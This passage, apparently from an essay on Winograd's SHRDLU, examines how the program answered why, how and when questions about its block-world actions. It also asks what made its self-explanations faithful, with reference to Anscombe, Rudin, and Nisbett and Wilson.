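He writes that SHRDLU could explain an action just by following the link to the action that started it, which is a little too simple. This is true of the later answers, but for the pyramid SHRDLU had to create the pickup event before there was a link to follow. NLI-GO stores pickups as it performs them, so it doesn't need an equivalent of TCTE-PICKUP.

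Most of the difficulties van Bergen describes came from the language. NLI-GO first had to complete the question, so van Bergen wrote a grammar rule for a bare "why". The rule finds the part of the previous sentence about the remembered action and copies it into the new question, which turns "Why?" into "Why did you pick it up?"

The copied "it" caused another problem because NLI-GO at first worked out the word's meaning from scratch and matched it to SHRDLU. The program had to keep the meaning that "it" already had in the "when" question.

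Once NLI-GO could find the reason, it replied, "To get rid of the green pyramid." This was correct, but SHRDLU had said "it". Van Bergen used centering theory, an account of how people keep track of what a conversation is about, to produce the pronoun. In his summary, if something was the preferred centre of attention in one sentence, it should remain so in the next. The person's question had referred to the pyramid as "it", so NLI-GO could do the same in its answer.

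The changes broke several exchanges that had worked before, and van Bergen wrote that the new framework was still "not at all robust".

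## Questions about how, when and what was there before

After the fifth "why" question, the person in the sample conversation asks, "How did you do it?" SHRDLU answers by following the same reason links down the goal tree instead of up. In the next three exchanges, the person asks how many objects the program touched, asks what the red cube used to support, and makes a claim about where the blocks used to be. For these, the program also needed ways to represent times and to work out what the scene had looked like.

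### One level down the goal tree

"It" refers to stacking up the three blocks, the event in the person's previous question. Winograd writes that the program answers "how" by looking at the subgoals that a goal called directly and describing those actions. The reply about the stack begins with "By" and lists six steps.

| Step in the reply | Objects it refers to |
|---|---|
| "putting a large red block on the table" | B6, the large red block |
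| "letting go of it" | B6 |
| "putting a large green cube on it" | B7, the green cube, on B6 |
| "letting go of that cube" | B7 |
| "putting the red cube on that cube" | B1, the little red cube, on B7 |
| "letting go of that cube" | B1 |

The reply does not mention the green pyramid, although the program could not have finished the stack without moving it. Getting rid of the pyramid was three recorded levels below the stacking, and the program lists only the first level.

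The person could have gone further down by asking how the program put the red cube on the green cube. Cleaning off the red cube seems to be the only event recorded directly below that goal, so the reply should have been "By cleaning off the red cube." This would be a strange explanation because it mentions a preparation but leaves out grasping and moving the cube, steps for which the program kept no events. An unrecorded goal can therefore remove the main part of the action from a "how" answer, while it only makes a "why" answer skip to a larger purpose.

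The three steps of letting go are harder to explain. In the thesis's simplified theorems, the theorem for placing an object ends by letting go of it, so letting go should not appear as a separate step beside putting a block somewhere. The full program must have arranged these goals differently, perhaps by having the theorem for stacking let go of each block itself. It must also have recorded letting go as an event. If it did so for every command, the worked example would have had six events instead of four.

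An event's property list recorded its reason but, as far as the thesis describes it, not its subgoals. To find the steps, the program probably searched the event list for events whose reason was the stacking. If so, asking one question could change the answer to another. For example, a search for how the program got rid of the pyramid would at first have found only one step, putting it on the table. If another question then led the program to infer that it had picked up the pyramid, the same search would have found that step too.

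Winograd was more concerned with making the reply readable. He shows that without "it" and "that", the reply would have said "a large red block" three times, and the person could not have told whether this was one block or several. The program therefore calls the first object in an answer "it" from then on, and uses "that" with a noun for any other object it mentions again. The last two steps are still ambiguous, because "that cube" means the green cube in one and the red cube in the next, and the person has to know that the program lets go of the block it has just put down.

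If the person asked how the program had performed a lowest-level action, it had no subgoals to list, so it replied that it could not analyse how.

### Saying when something happened

SHRDLU's clock counted motions, so a time such as 14 would have meant nothing to the person. The program answered "when" questions by naming the top-level goal it had been carrying out when the event happened. For example, it said that it had picked up the green pyramid while it was stacking up the three blocks.

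The person learns from this answer which command the pickup was part of, but not where the pickup came in the sequence. The program would have given the same answer about any other step in building the stack.

The answer would also be useless if the question was about the top-level goal itself, because it would say that the program built the stack while it was building the stack. In that case, the program said "Before" and named the next top-level goal. In the sample conversation, the person's next request for an action after the stack was to put a small block on the green cube that supported a pyramid. The only small block was the little red cube, so if the person had asked when the program built the stack, it should have replied that this was before it put the red cube on a large green cube.

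If the program had just achieved the goal, it said "Just now." It also had the fixed answer "Never."

### The four parts of a time

A question can also refer to a time. In one of Winograd's examples, the user asks whether the program picked something up while it was building the stack. The program first searches for the event of building the stack, which can have happened at any time in the past. It then uses the start and end of that event as limits when it searches for a pickup.

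The program stores these limits in a structure with four parts:

1. the tense, such as past or present;
2. whether the verb is progressive;
3. a start limit;
4. an end limit.

Either limit can be missing. For "You built it after time 24", the structure is `(PAST) NIL 24 NIL`. The first NIL means the verb is not progressive (a T would mean it is), and the second means there is no end limit.

Winograd calls a verb progressive if it presents something as continuing over a period. "Know" and "support" are always progressive. "Build" is progressive in "I was building it" but not in "I built it", which presents the action as a completed whole. The program requires a non-progressive action to begin after the start limit and end before the end limit, and a progressive one to begin before the start limit and end after the end limit.

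In Winograd's example, event 23 begins at time 3 and ends at time 7. "You hit it during event 23" becomes `(PAST) NIL 3 7`, which means the hit has to begin after time 3 and end before time 7.

"You were hitting it during event 23" becomes `(PAST) T 7 3`. The limits look reversed, but they follow from the rule for progressive verbs. The hitting has to begin before time 7, when the event ends, and end after time 3, when the event begins. Any hitting that overlaps with the event meets both conditions, even if it began earlier or continued afterwards. Some possible times show the difference:

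| When the hitting took place | "You hit it" | "You were hitting it" |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | No | No |
| From 1 to 4 | No | Yes |
| From 4 to 5 | Yes | Yes |
| From 5 to 9 | No | Yes |
| From 1 to 9 | No | Yes |

Some verbs allow two readings. If a person asks whether the red block touched the green one while the program was building the stack, the person could mean either that the blocks were in contact during that time or that they came into contact then. "Support" allows only the first reading, and "hit" only the second.

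Winograd limited the program to events that had happened or were happening, and left out future, possible and conditional ones. This let him put every event on a single line of numbered times. Kahn (1975), in *Mechanization of Temporal Knowledge*, describes situations where such a line is not enough. Suppose event A came four months after event B, and B came six weeks before event C. A program should be able to work out how long after C event A happened, even without a date for any of them. Kahn also points out that a statement such as "a few weeks ago I had a cold" loses some of its meaning if a program turns it into a date.

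Kahn built a program to handle times of this kind, and wrote that researchers working with toy blocks had mostly left time out or treated it superficially. A numbered timeline was enough for SHRDLU because it carried out every event itself and read the clock as it planned each one.

### Times that carry over

People do not usually repeat the time in every question. In Winograd's example, someone asks whether the program picked up a red block while it was building the tower, hears that it didn't, and then asks, "Did you pick up a green one?" The second question is also about the time when the program was building the tower.

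If two sentences in a row were in the past tense and the second gave no time of its own, the program used the time from the first. A person could therefore mention a period once and then ask a series of questions about it. This may be why the program took "When did you pick it up?" to be about its first pickup of the green pyramid. The program also used the main time from the previous sentence to interpret words such as "then".

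The rule could also mislead. Suppose the person asks what the program touched while it was building the stack, and then asks, "Did you touch the blue block?" The program had put the blue block in the box long before, but it would check only the time when it was building the stack and answer no. This answer is correct for that period, but a person who meant the whole conversation would wrongly believe the program hadn't touched the block at all, and the reply wouldn't show which period the program had used.

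Descriptions of objects raise a similar problem, because a person can describe an object as it is now or as it was at the time of the event. In Winograd's two examples, many rich men made their fortunes during the Depression, and many rich men lost theirs. The first example is about men who are rich now, and the second is about men who were rich then. SHRDLU gave a description the same time as the smallest clause containing it, so it would have taken both sentences to be about men who were rich during the Depression. Winograd called this rule only an approximation.

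### Four objects touched

After asking "How did you do it?", the user asks, "How many objects did you touch while you were doing it?" The program replies, "Four of them."

The four must be the three blocks in the stack and the green pyramid. The program had not listed the pyramid among the main steps in its earlier "how" answer, but it still had a record of moving it.

The count also supports the first step in the "how" answer. In his comment on the original command, Winograd describes the program putting a green cube on the large red block, but does not mention that the red block moved. If the program had left the red block where it was, it would have touched only three objects. The block was probably already on the table, and the program seems to have picked it up and put it down elsewhere on the table.

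The answer "four" is correct only for the period when SHRDLU was building the stack. By this point in the conversation, it had moved five objects, because it had also put the blue block in the box. A program that ignored the words "while you were doing it" would have answered "five".

The thesis does not include the theorem for touching. The program could have counted the different objects in the motion record between the start and end of the stacking. It could also have inferred a pickup from each recorded event. The program dated an inferred pickup to the end of the larger event, and the red cube was the last block to go on the stack, so the cube's pickup would have had the same time as the end of the stacking. In that case, the program could have reached a count of four only if its check accepted an event that ended exactly at the limit.

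### What the red cube had supported

Next, the person asks, "What did the red cube support before you started to clean it off?" The program replies, "The green pyramid."

Micro-Planner could not answer a question about the past by looking up an assertion, because the assertions about the scene described only the present. The program's definitions of words such as "contain" included a place for a time. For a question about the present, the program removed the time so that the goal could match a stored assertion. For one about the past, the time stayed in the goal as an extra item, and Micro-Planner had to use a theorem that accepted a time.

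Winograd explains this with the relation #ON. These are the goals for asking whether block B1 is on B2 and whether it was on B2 at some earlier time:

```
(THGOAL (#ON :B1 :B2) (THUSE TC-ON))
(THGOAL (#ON :B1 :B2 $?TIME) (THUSE TCT-ON))
```

TC-ON first checks whether B2 directly supports B1. If not, it looks for the object that does and tries to prove that that object is on B2. A block at the top of a stack therefore counts as being on every block below it. TCT-ON does the same for the time specified in the goal. Winograd wrote similar theorems for the other spatial relations and for properties that could change, such as an object's position and whether its top was clear.

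These theorems relied on the motion record. The program could find where an object was at a given time by looking up the object's last move before then. If the object had not moved by that time, the program needed its starting position. The program erased an object's old position when the object moved, so it must have kept the starting positions somewhere else, perhaps as the first entries in the motion record.

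To answer the question about the red cube, the program first had to find the event of cleaning off the cube and use its start time as a limit. Neither the cube nor the pyramid had moved before then. In the starting data, the cube is at (100 100 0) and the pyramid at (100 100 100), where the last number is the height. The pyramid was directly above the cube, so by the program's simple rule for support, the cube was holding it up.

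The answer is correct, but it is weak evidence that the program reconstructed the earlier scene. After building the stack, the program had moved the red cube to another green cube and put the green pyramid back on the red cube, so the red cube was supporting the pyramid again at the time of the question. A program that ignored "before you started to clean it off" and looked only at the current scene would also have replied, "The green pyramid." A better test would have been to ask what the red cube supported just after the program cleaned it off, because it supported nothing then.

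### Five blocks or four

The person then types a statement, "There were five blocks to the left of the box then." The program replies, "No, only four of them," and lists the four, which are both green cubes, the large red block and the little red cube.

Earlier in the conversation, the program had accepted the person's statements about which objects they liked, because it had no other source for this. But it had complete information about where objects were, so it checked any statement about location. It took "then" to mean the time in the previous question, before it started to clean off the red cube.

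The program did not store "left" or "right" as facts about pairs of objects, and it had no separate relation for "left". To check whether a block was left of the box, it compared their coordinates to see whether the box was to the right of the block. For a past time, it had to use the coordinates from that time. The fifth block was the blue one, which was already inside the box.

When the conversation began, however, all five blocks were to the left of the box. The thesis's starting data put the blue block there, and the program moved it into the box only at the third command. The start of the conversation was also before the program started to clean off the red cube, so in one sense the person's statement was true.

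The rule for progressive verbs explains why the program disagreed. Being to the left of something is a progressive state, and "before" sets an end limit, so the state has to last beyond that limit. The blue block did not count because it had stopped being to the left of the box well before the program began cleaning off the red cube. The program took "before you started" to mean just before the cleaning began, as most people would.

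This reply would also have been the same for the current scene, because the blue block was still in the box when the person made the statement and the other four blocks were still to the left of it. SHRDLU could have given two of its three answers about the past from the current scene alone, but not the number of objects touched.

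## Questions about itself that SHRDLU could not answer

Near the end of the sample conversation, SHRDLU confirms that it has picked up superblock, and the person asks, "Why did you drop it?" The program first says that it takes "it" to mean superblock, then replies, "I can't explain a non-existent event."

### An event that never happened

The refusal is correct because the question falsely assumes that the program dropped the block. The program could not have dropped it, because the theorem for letting go of an object fails unless something is supporting the object.

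SHRDLU had let go of superblock, though, when it put the block in the box. Its answer about how it built the stack included letting go of each block, so it must have treated dropping and letting go as different actions. The thesis doesn't include the definition of "drop". If Winograd had defined the word as letting go, the program might have found an event and given a reason.

Something can happen without the program storing an event for it. SHRDLU had no stored event for picking up the green pyramid until it inferred one, so if it had relied only on stored events, it would have answered that it had not picked the pyramid up. Dropping carried no such risk because nothing in the simulation could fall. A block could slip out of a physical robot's hand without any theorem running, and then a reply that the robot had dropped nothing would be false.

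SHRDLU refused to give a purpose for dropping superblock, which it had not done. This refusal is better evidence that it consulted its record than "To get rid of it," the purpose it gave for having picked up the pyramid. A program that answers every "why" question with a plausible purpose would also have given one for dropping superblock.

### Where the record stopped

SHRDLU replied "I can't analyze how" to questions about lowest-level actions because, as Winograd explains, it could not analyse its own programs.

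To let go of a block, SHRDLU checked that something was supporting the block and added an instruction to its plan. When it carried out the plan, this instruction switched off an indicator that made the block move with the hand. But these steps were inside the procedures, and the program recorded no events for them.

It may have given the same reply about some larger goals. Suppose the hand is empty and the person asks the program to pick up a block with nothing on it. The theorem for picking things up sets up two subgoals, grasping the block and raising the hand, but the program probably recorded neither as an event. If it looked for steps only in the event list, it would have found none and replied that it could not analyse how it had picked up the block, even though the goal tree contained both subgoals.

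### Two pyramids

Earlier in the conversation, the person asks the program to stack up two pyramids. It replies, "I can't." Winograd comments only that the robot tries and fails. A pyramid has no flat top for the other one to stand on, but the program doesn't mention this.

SHRDLU gave the same fixed reply, "I can't", to any command it could not carry out, whether the task was always impossible or only impossible at the moment. For example, its theorem for making space does not work on the box, so a request to put a block in a full box would probably have produced that reply, even though the program could have obeyed after taking something out.

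The failed attempt left no event, because a theorem records an event as its last step. If the person had asked "Why?", the program might have replied that it could not explain a non-existent event. That reply would have been true of the stack, but the person would have been asking about the attempt.

Recording every failure would not have been enough to answer the question. The *Beginner's Guide to Micro-PLANNER* (1974), a Stanford course handout, includes a trace of a program clearing the top of a block. The program puts the object in the way on the table, but at least six goals fail in the process. The trace lists each failed goal's number and the word "FAILED", but not the cause.

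Many failures in SHRDLU's planning are routine. For instance, the theorem for grasping checks whether the hand is already holding the object. If it isn't, that goal fails and the theorem goes on to the next step. To explain why it could not stack the pyramids, SHRDLU would have had to distinguish the failure that prevented the stacking from the routine ones.

Just before giving this command, the person had asked, "Can a pyramid support a pyramid?" and the program had replied, "I don't know." It had answered yes when asked whether a block could support a pyramid, because it found an example in the scene. It found no pyramid supporting another, but this did not show that it was impossible. Winograd comments that there was no easy way to tell without examining the robot's programs.

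The stored assertions could even have suggested the wrong answer. One was that the top of the green pyramid was clear, which meant only that nothing was resting on it. The rule that prevented the program from putting anything there must have been in its procedures.

Trying and failing to stack two pyramids did not help the program answer the question either. If the person had asked again, the program would have looked for an example, found none and replied "I don't know" a second time. The program kept no record of the failure. Such a record would have been relevant evidence, but it would not have settled the question, because a single failure could have had another cause, such as a lack of room.

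### Why a green cube and not a pyramid?

The program could also carry out a command without being able to explain a choice it had made. The person asked for a stack of three blocks, one of which could be either a green cube or a pyramid. The scene contained two green cubes and three pyramids, and the program used a green cube. Its record did not include why it had not used a pyramid, so it could not have answered that question even if the person had found a way to ask it.

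The event for the stack listed only the blocks that the program had used. If the person had asked why it put the green cube on the red block, it would have replied that it did so to stack up the three blocks. This is true, but it would have been just as true if the program had used a pyramid instead of the cube. A contrastive question ("Why this and not that?") is about what made the difference between two alternatives, but a reason link gives a purpose that both could have served.

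Even a reader of the thesis can't be sure why the program chose the cube. Micro-Planner has a function called THOR that tries a list of expressions in order and stops at the first that succeeds. Another function, THAMONG, does the same with a list of possible values for a variable. If the program turned the request into such a list, it may have tried a green cube first because the person mentioned it first.

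SHRDLU may also have tried a pyramid first and failed. Or it may have given priority to objects that were ready to use, since Winograd notes that it chose the green cube with nothing on it; the other green cube had the red pyramid on top. All of these explanations fit the same stack and the same event.

If the program chose a green cube because of the order of its list, a faithful answer would be that it tried the cube and it worked. It would have had no reason for rejecting the pyramids because it would never have considered them. Nor would it have chosen the cube to make a steadier stack, though the person might find that explanation more plausible.

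The modern port described in *SHRDLU* prints a message when it chooses an object. When told to find a block taller than the one it is holding, it prints that it is choosing block B10. The message shows which block the program chose, but not which other blocks it considered or why it rejected them.

### Attempts that the program abandoned

Micro-Planner had to keep track of its choices while it was working so that it could backtrack. The *Micro-Planner Reference Manual* (Sussman and Winograd, 1972) says that the program kept enough information to change any decision, including which assertion or theorem to use. SHRDLU's events did not preserve this information for later questions.

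The theorem for getting rid of an object shows what the events left out. In Winograd's simplified version, the main part is:

```
(THOR
   (THGOAL (#PUTON $?X :TABLE) (THUSE TC-PUTON))
   (THGOAL (#PUTON $?X $?Y) (THUSE TC-PUTON)))
```

To get rid of an object, SHRDLU first tries to put it on the table. If this fails, it tries to put the object on something else. Suppose it gets rid of the green pyramid by putting it on the blue block. If the person asks why it put the pyramid there, it can reply, "To get rid of it." But it cannot say why it did not use the table, although it tried the table first.

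This could have happened in two ways. If the table had no room, the theorem for putting the pyramid there would have failed before it recorded an event. Alternatively, the program might have found room, finished planning the move and recorded an event, then backtracked because the pyramid would be in the way of a later step.

Backtracking would have removed this event's assertion, though the event's name may have stayed on the event list. Its times and reason link may have survived too, because the theorem for inferring pickups stores these with ordinary LISP commands, and the unprinted code for completing events may have done the same. The program would then have kept the abandoned event's name and reason link but lost the objects involved, which were recorded only in the assertion.

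Because the program leaves out abandoned attempts, it cannot explain some of the actions that replaced them. Its answers about its actions are still true, since the hand never carried those attempts out. A few events indirectly reveal an earlier failure. For example, the theorem for putting one object on another looks for an empty space before it tries to make one, so an event for making space shows that the program had not found enough room.

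Gerald Sussman, who had helped to write Micro-Planner, later worked on a rule-based system that kept a different kind of record. *AMORD* (de Kleer, Doyle and colleagues, 1977) describes how this system automatically tracks data dependencies, which link a conclusion to the information it rests on. Such a record could help a program identify the fact that ruled out an alternative, something SHRDLU's reason links could not do.

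### "How do you build stacks?"

Winograd wanted SHRDLU to be able to describe its methods as well as its past actions. In a section on future development, he proposed that it answer "How do you build stacks?" by examining its own programs and turning them into English. In his sample answer, the program finds a space, chooses blocks, puts one of them on that space, and continues. He thought Planner's goals and subgoals were ideal for this kind of description.

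SHRDLU could already answer "How did you do it?" about a particular stack by listing the steps it had recorded. A description of its general method would also need to include steps that the program repeats and alternatives that it uses only when something fails. The theorems contain this information, as some examples show:

| Goal | How the program did it once | How it does it in general |
|---|---|---|
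| Clear the top of a block | It got rid of the green pyramid. | It gets rid of whatever is on the block until nothing is left. |
| Get rid of an object | It put the object on the table. | It tries the table first, then other places. |
| Put one object on another | It made space and put the object there. | It looks for a space, makes one if necessary and puts the object there. |

A theorem gives the general method for an act, but it is not enough to explain a particular act because it does not show which alternative the program used that time. The event list can show this, but not what the program would have done in a different scene.

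The program also had no general way to describe its theorems in English. Winograd writes that it could describe specific objects and simple events, but could not turn an arbitrary Planner expression into English. It could turn some English sentences into theorems. When the person in the sample conversation says that they like blocks that are not red but don't like anything that supports a pyramid, the program creates two new theorems about what the person likes.

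Some of SHRDLU's methods would have been hard to describe even with a way to translate goals. To find a space, the program calculates with the sizes and positions of objects, and the theorem for placing an object calls LISP functions to check that the space is clear and has support. These calculations are not subgoals, so following the goal structure would not explain them. The answer to whether one pyramid can support another may also be in these calculations.

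Combining a theorem with the event list could answer some questions about why the program did one thing rather than another. In the example of the pyramid on the blue block, the theorem shows that the program tries the table first, and the event shows that it used the blue block. The program could infer that it had tried the table and failed, but not whether the table was full or the pyramid would have been in the way there.

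## What made SHRDLU's explanations true

Several separate conditions had to hold for SHRDLU's explanations to be true, and the program's readability helped with only some of them. Anyone who can read Micro-Planner can read SHRDLU's theorems, and its makers could read and name its working steps. But a readable program can still produce false explanations. If Winograd had added a line that answered every "why" question with "To get rid of it", the program would have been just as easy to read.

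### The goal had to cause the action

Micro-Planner runs a theorem to achieve a goal, so the green pyramid would have stayed on the red cube without the goal of getting rid of it. If the cube's top had been clear from the start, Winograd explains, a stored assertion would have satisfied the goal of clearing it, and no theorem would have run. The answer "To clean off the red cube" therefore implies, as a reader can check, that the program would have left the pyramid alone if it had been somewhere else.

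A program would fail this condition if it followed a stored list of hand movements and recorded goals that had no effect on those movements. Its recorded events could still look exactly like SHRDLU's.

The action did not have to be useful for the explanation to be true, though. Suppose the theorem for making space removes a small pyramid from a corner and then a large block, and removing the block alone would have been enough. Making space is still the true reason for moving the pyramid, because that goal led to the move.

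### The record had to depend on the run

SHRDLU created most of its events by running the theorems that planned the actions. If a separate program had written the events by watching the screen instead, they could not have shown whether the person had asked for one move or two, just as the motion record could not. The program would have had to guess the purpose, though many of its guesses would have been right. The separate explaining component that Jacovi and Goldberg describe is in much the same position.

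Winograd put the recording steps inside the theorems, which kept the record short but relied on him to label each theorem correctly. The language itself could instead have logged every goal, as Micro-Planner's trace did. Such a log doesn't depend on a programmer's labels, but it is filled with records of routine failures.

### The answer had to come from the record

A reader with a working copy of SHRDLU could test this condition. After the program has built the stack, the reader would change the WHY property of the event for getting rid of the green pyramid, so that it points to the stacking instead of to cleaning off the red cube. The reader would then ask why the program got rid of the pyramid. If the program uses the record, it should answer that it did so to stack up the three blocks. If it still replies "To clean off the red cube", the answer comes from somewhere other than the record.

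The changed answer would leave out a step, and a link to an unrelated event would produce a false answer, so a program can be wrong about what it did even when it reports its record accurately.

The condition also fails if a program makes up a reason when it cannot find one. In his 1973 chapter, Winograd writes that SHRDLU's answer routines checked for "loaded" questions, which presuppose something untrue. One of these checks made SHRDLU refuse to explain dropping superblock. A gap in the record would not have been enough to produce the refusal, since a programmer could just as easily have filled it with a stock reason.

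### The goal names had to match English verbs

SHRDLU's goals have names that look like English, but each theorem does something more specific than its name suggests.

| Goal | What the theorem does | What the English might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| #GET-RID-OF | Tries to put the object on the table, then on anything else | The object is unwanted |
| #PICKUP | Grasps the object, first clearing it if necessary, and raises the hand | The hand only lifts the object |
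| #STACKUP | Stacks the objects in order of size | The objects can go in any order |

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, criticised names of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He wrote that a programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood.

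If Winograd had renamed #GET-RID-OF in this way throughout the program, the blocks would have moved as before. The reply could have stayed the same too, because a separate small program supplied the English for each type of event. Nothing in SHRDLU checked that "get rid of" was a fair description of what the theorem did. Winograd judged that it was. Transparency by construction helped most here, because readers can read the theorem and decide whether they agree.

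The program also had to match the person's questions to its record correctly. According to Winograd's 1973 chapter, the program took "pick up" to mean grasping and lifting if the person named one object, but it took "Pick up all of your toys" to mean putting them away in the box. If the program had understood the command in one sense and a later question about it in the other, it could have looked for the wrong event and given a wrong answer even though its record was accurate.

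### The hand had to follow the plan

SHRDLU's theorems recorded events during planning, so the recorded events appear to describe the plan rather than the movements. This is an inference, since Winograd doesn't say so.

The course notes *SHRDLU* describe a convention that separated planning a move from making it. The function for moving made the hand move only when its name had exclamation marks around it. Otherwise, the program just worked out whether and how to move. The notes suggest that deleting all the exclamation marks would leave SHRDLU unable to act on its decisions. If the events described the plan, this version would still have a full event list, and it could explain why it had picked up a pyramid even though the pyramid had never left the red cube.

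Shakey, a mobile robot built at the Stanford Research Institute in the same period, had a program called PLANEX that checked during execution whether the rest of the plan could still work. SHRDLU had no such check. But even if a physical hand had dropped the green pyramid on the way to the table, "To get rid of it" would still have correctly explained why the hand had picked it up.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew a similar distinction in *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the mistake is in the list, whereas if the shopper's doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. SHRDLU seems to have made its event list before acting, like the shopper, and then used it as a record of what it had done, like the detective.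 Its explanations were still true because the simulated hand always carried out the listed actions correctly.

### A pickup that never happened

SHRDLU correctly inferred that it had picked up the green pyramid. Its hand was empty, so it could not have put the pyramid on the table without picking it up first. The goal of getting rid of the pyramid was above the grasp in the goal tree, so "to get rid of it" is a faithful explanation, even though the program added the link only when the person asked.

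But the printed theorem for inferring pickups does not check whether the hand was already holding the object. This matters at the start of the sample conversation, when the person asks SHRDLU to pick up a big red block and it does. Two commands later, the person asks it to put a taller block in the box, so it has to get rid of the red one first.

Suppose the person then asks, "Did you pick up the red block while you were putting the blue block in the box?" The correct answer is no, because the program only put the red block down during that time. The stored pickup is too early to count, so the theorem searches the event list, finds that the program got rid of the red block, and infers a second pickup. The program would answer yes and, if asked why, would reply, "To get rid of it."

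This assumes that the program's time check accepts an event that begins at the very start of the period, and that the program Winograd ran had the same gap as the printed theorem. If both are true, the answer that was true of the green pyramid would be false of the red block but would sound just as plausible. The program would also keep the false event and could use it in later answers.

So a readable program with an accurate record could still give a false explanation. Someone can find the mistake more than fifty years later because the theorem is readable, but that would not have helped the person at the terminal.

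### Readable programs and programs that keep records

Without the recording steps, SHRDLU's theorems would have been slightly easier to read, but the program could not have looked up why it had moved the green pyramid. A person with the theorems, the starting scene and the list of commands could have worked out the reason, but only by repeating the program's planning by hand.

A program can also keep a good record of steps whose workings nobody can read. Suppose a programmer replaced SHRDLU's procedure for finding an empty space with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on large numbers of learned numerical values. The theorems that called the procedure would be unchanged, so the program could still correctly say that it put the pyramid on the table to get rid of it. It could not say why it chose that spot on the table, but the original SHRDLU couldn't either, because it kept no record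 of how it calculated the spot.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She is mainly concerned with the second, simpler model that people build to explain one they can't read. She argues that if the second model matched the first completely, nobody would need the first. Otherwise, the second model is wrong in some cases, and a user may not know which.

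One of her examples is predicting whether a person will be arrested again within two years. COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used, keeps its formula secret. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that predicts an arrest if the person:

- is male and aged 18 to 20;
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences; or
- has more than three prior offences.

The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, and anyone can apply them by hand. The rule that produces a prediction is also its explanation, so the explanation doesn't come from a second model that might not match the first.

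Critics have questioned whether simple kinds of model are always easy to understand. Zachary Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a model which only adds up weighted inputs can be harder to follow than a small neural network if the inputs number in the thousands. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a model with only two inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

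Rudin's argument is strongest for data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences, and is harder to apply to language. SHRDLU was a serious attempt at a readable program that could hold a conversation, and it worked when the subject was a table of toy blocks.

The argument also applies less fully to SHRDLU than it seems to. Explaining a rule list's output requires no record of the past, since the same inputs always lead to the same rule. SHRDLU could move the same pyramid for different reasons at different times, so it had to save the reason for each move.

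### Nisbett and Wilson's evidence about people

People usually have to explain their choices without such a record. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who ran the stockings experiment, described another experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. Learning that pair made them more likely to say Tide. When asked why, they hardly ever mentioned the word pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

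Nisbett and Wilson noticed that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that both groups relied on shared ideas about what usually causes what. On this account, a person's explanation is correct when the usual cause happens to be the real one.

SHRDLU inferred pickups in a similar way, using a general rule that it must first have picked up any object it had put somewhere. The rule worked for the green pyramid but not for the red block. SHRDLU needed no such rule for the rest of the chain because it had saved those links while planning.

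The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon objected in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that many of the studies had asked people about things they had never attended to, or had asked too late. They argued that people can report fairly accurately on what they are attending to while they work. This weakens the contrast with SHRDLU, because a person who thinks aloud while stacking blocks also makes a record at the time. However, the reason the person gives may not be the one that caused the action.

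### Anscombe's series of "why" questions

For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. In her main example, a man is pumping poisoned water into a house. He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the water tank, and filling the tank to poison the people inside. She argues that this is one action with four descriptions, and each description gives the reason for the one before.

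Part of SHRDLU's chain has the same form. Getting rid of the green pyramid and cleaning off the red cube were the same movement under two descriptions. Cleaning off the red cube was only a preparation for another movement, putting it on the green cube. The reason links do not distinguish between these cases, but they show which goal called for which, and that is enough to answer "why" in both.

The two chains end differently. Anscombe argued that a person's reasons have to end in something the person can see as good in some way. If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, people will ask what he wants it for, and it makes little sense for him to reply that he just wants it. SHRDLU's chain stops at "Because you asked me to". A person who said this could go on to explain why they complied, perhaps to be helpful or to get paid. SHRDLU had only a special symbol at the end of its chain, with no larger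 goal above it.

### Did SHRDLU understand "its own motives"?

Winograd's comment that SHRDLU had "some understanding of its own motives" is easiest to defend using his own view of meaning. In the 1973 chapter, he writes that the meaning of a concept depends on its connections with all the other concepts in a person's model of the world. SHRDLU's concept of getting rid of something was connected to a method for doing it, a record of having done it, and the larger goals it could serve. The program could use these connections to answer questions and reject a question about something it hadn't done. If understanding comes in degrees, this could count as a small amount of understanding.

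Margaret Boden, a philosopher who worked on AI and psychology, was sympathetic to this way of describing programs. In *Machines with a Point of View*, in the London Review of Books, Hilary Putnam quotes a claim that fits her work: machines now have "a point of view of their own". According to the same passage, these machines use a model of the world and of their own actions in it to deliberate about what to do. On this view, the important thing is that a machine's representation of its goals helps control what it does. SHRDLU meets that standard, at least while it is planning.

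In a more specific comparison with people, the course notes say that a robot with a repressed goal, one it could not get at, would have to say "I don't know" or invent a plausible reason. They add that SHRDLU avoids this because it stores the complete goal tree, but in fact it stored only selected goals. When a goal was missing, SHRDLU neither said "I don't know" nor invented a reason. It gave the next recorded goal up the tree as the reason, so the person could not tell that it had left anything out.

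The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that a small artificial world leaves out what gives human concepts their meaning. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he discussed SHRDLU's use of the word "own". (In the 1973 version of the sample conversation, the person says they own certain blocks. The thesis has "like" instead.) Herbert Simon had already conceded that the program did not understand owning, because it could not, for example, remember how it had acquired a box or check for a receipt. Dreyfus replied that even with these abilities, the program would still have to understand that it could not own anything, because it did not belong to a community in which owning made sense.

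The same objection applies to motives. People get rid of things that are in the way of something they care about. SHRDLU also got rid of things that were in its way, but it had no stake in whether the stack got built. Winograd later came much closer to Dreyfus's position. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that a program like SHRDLU is limited to the objects, properties and relations that its programmer has spelled out.

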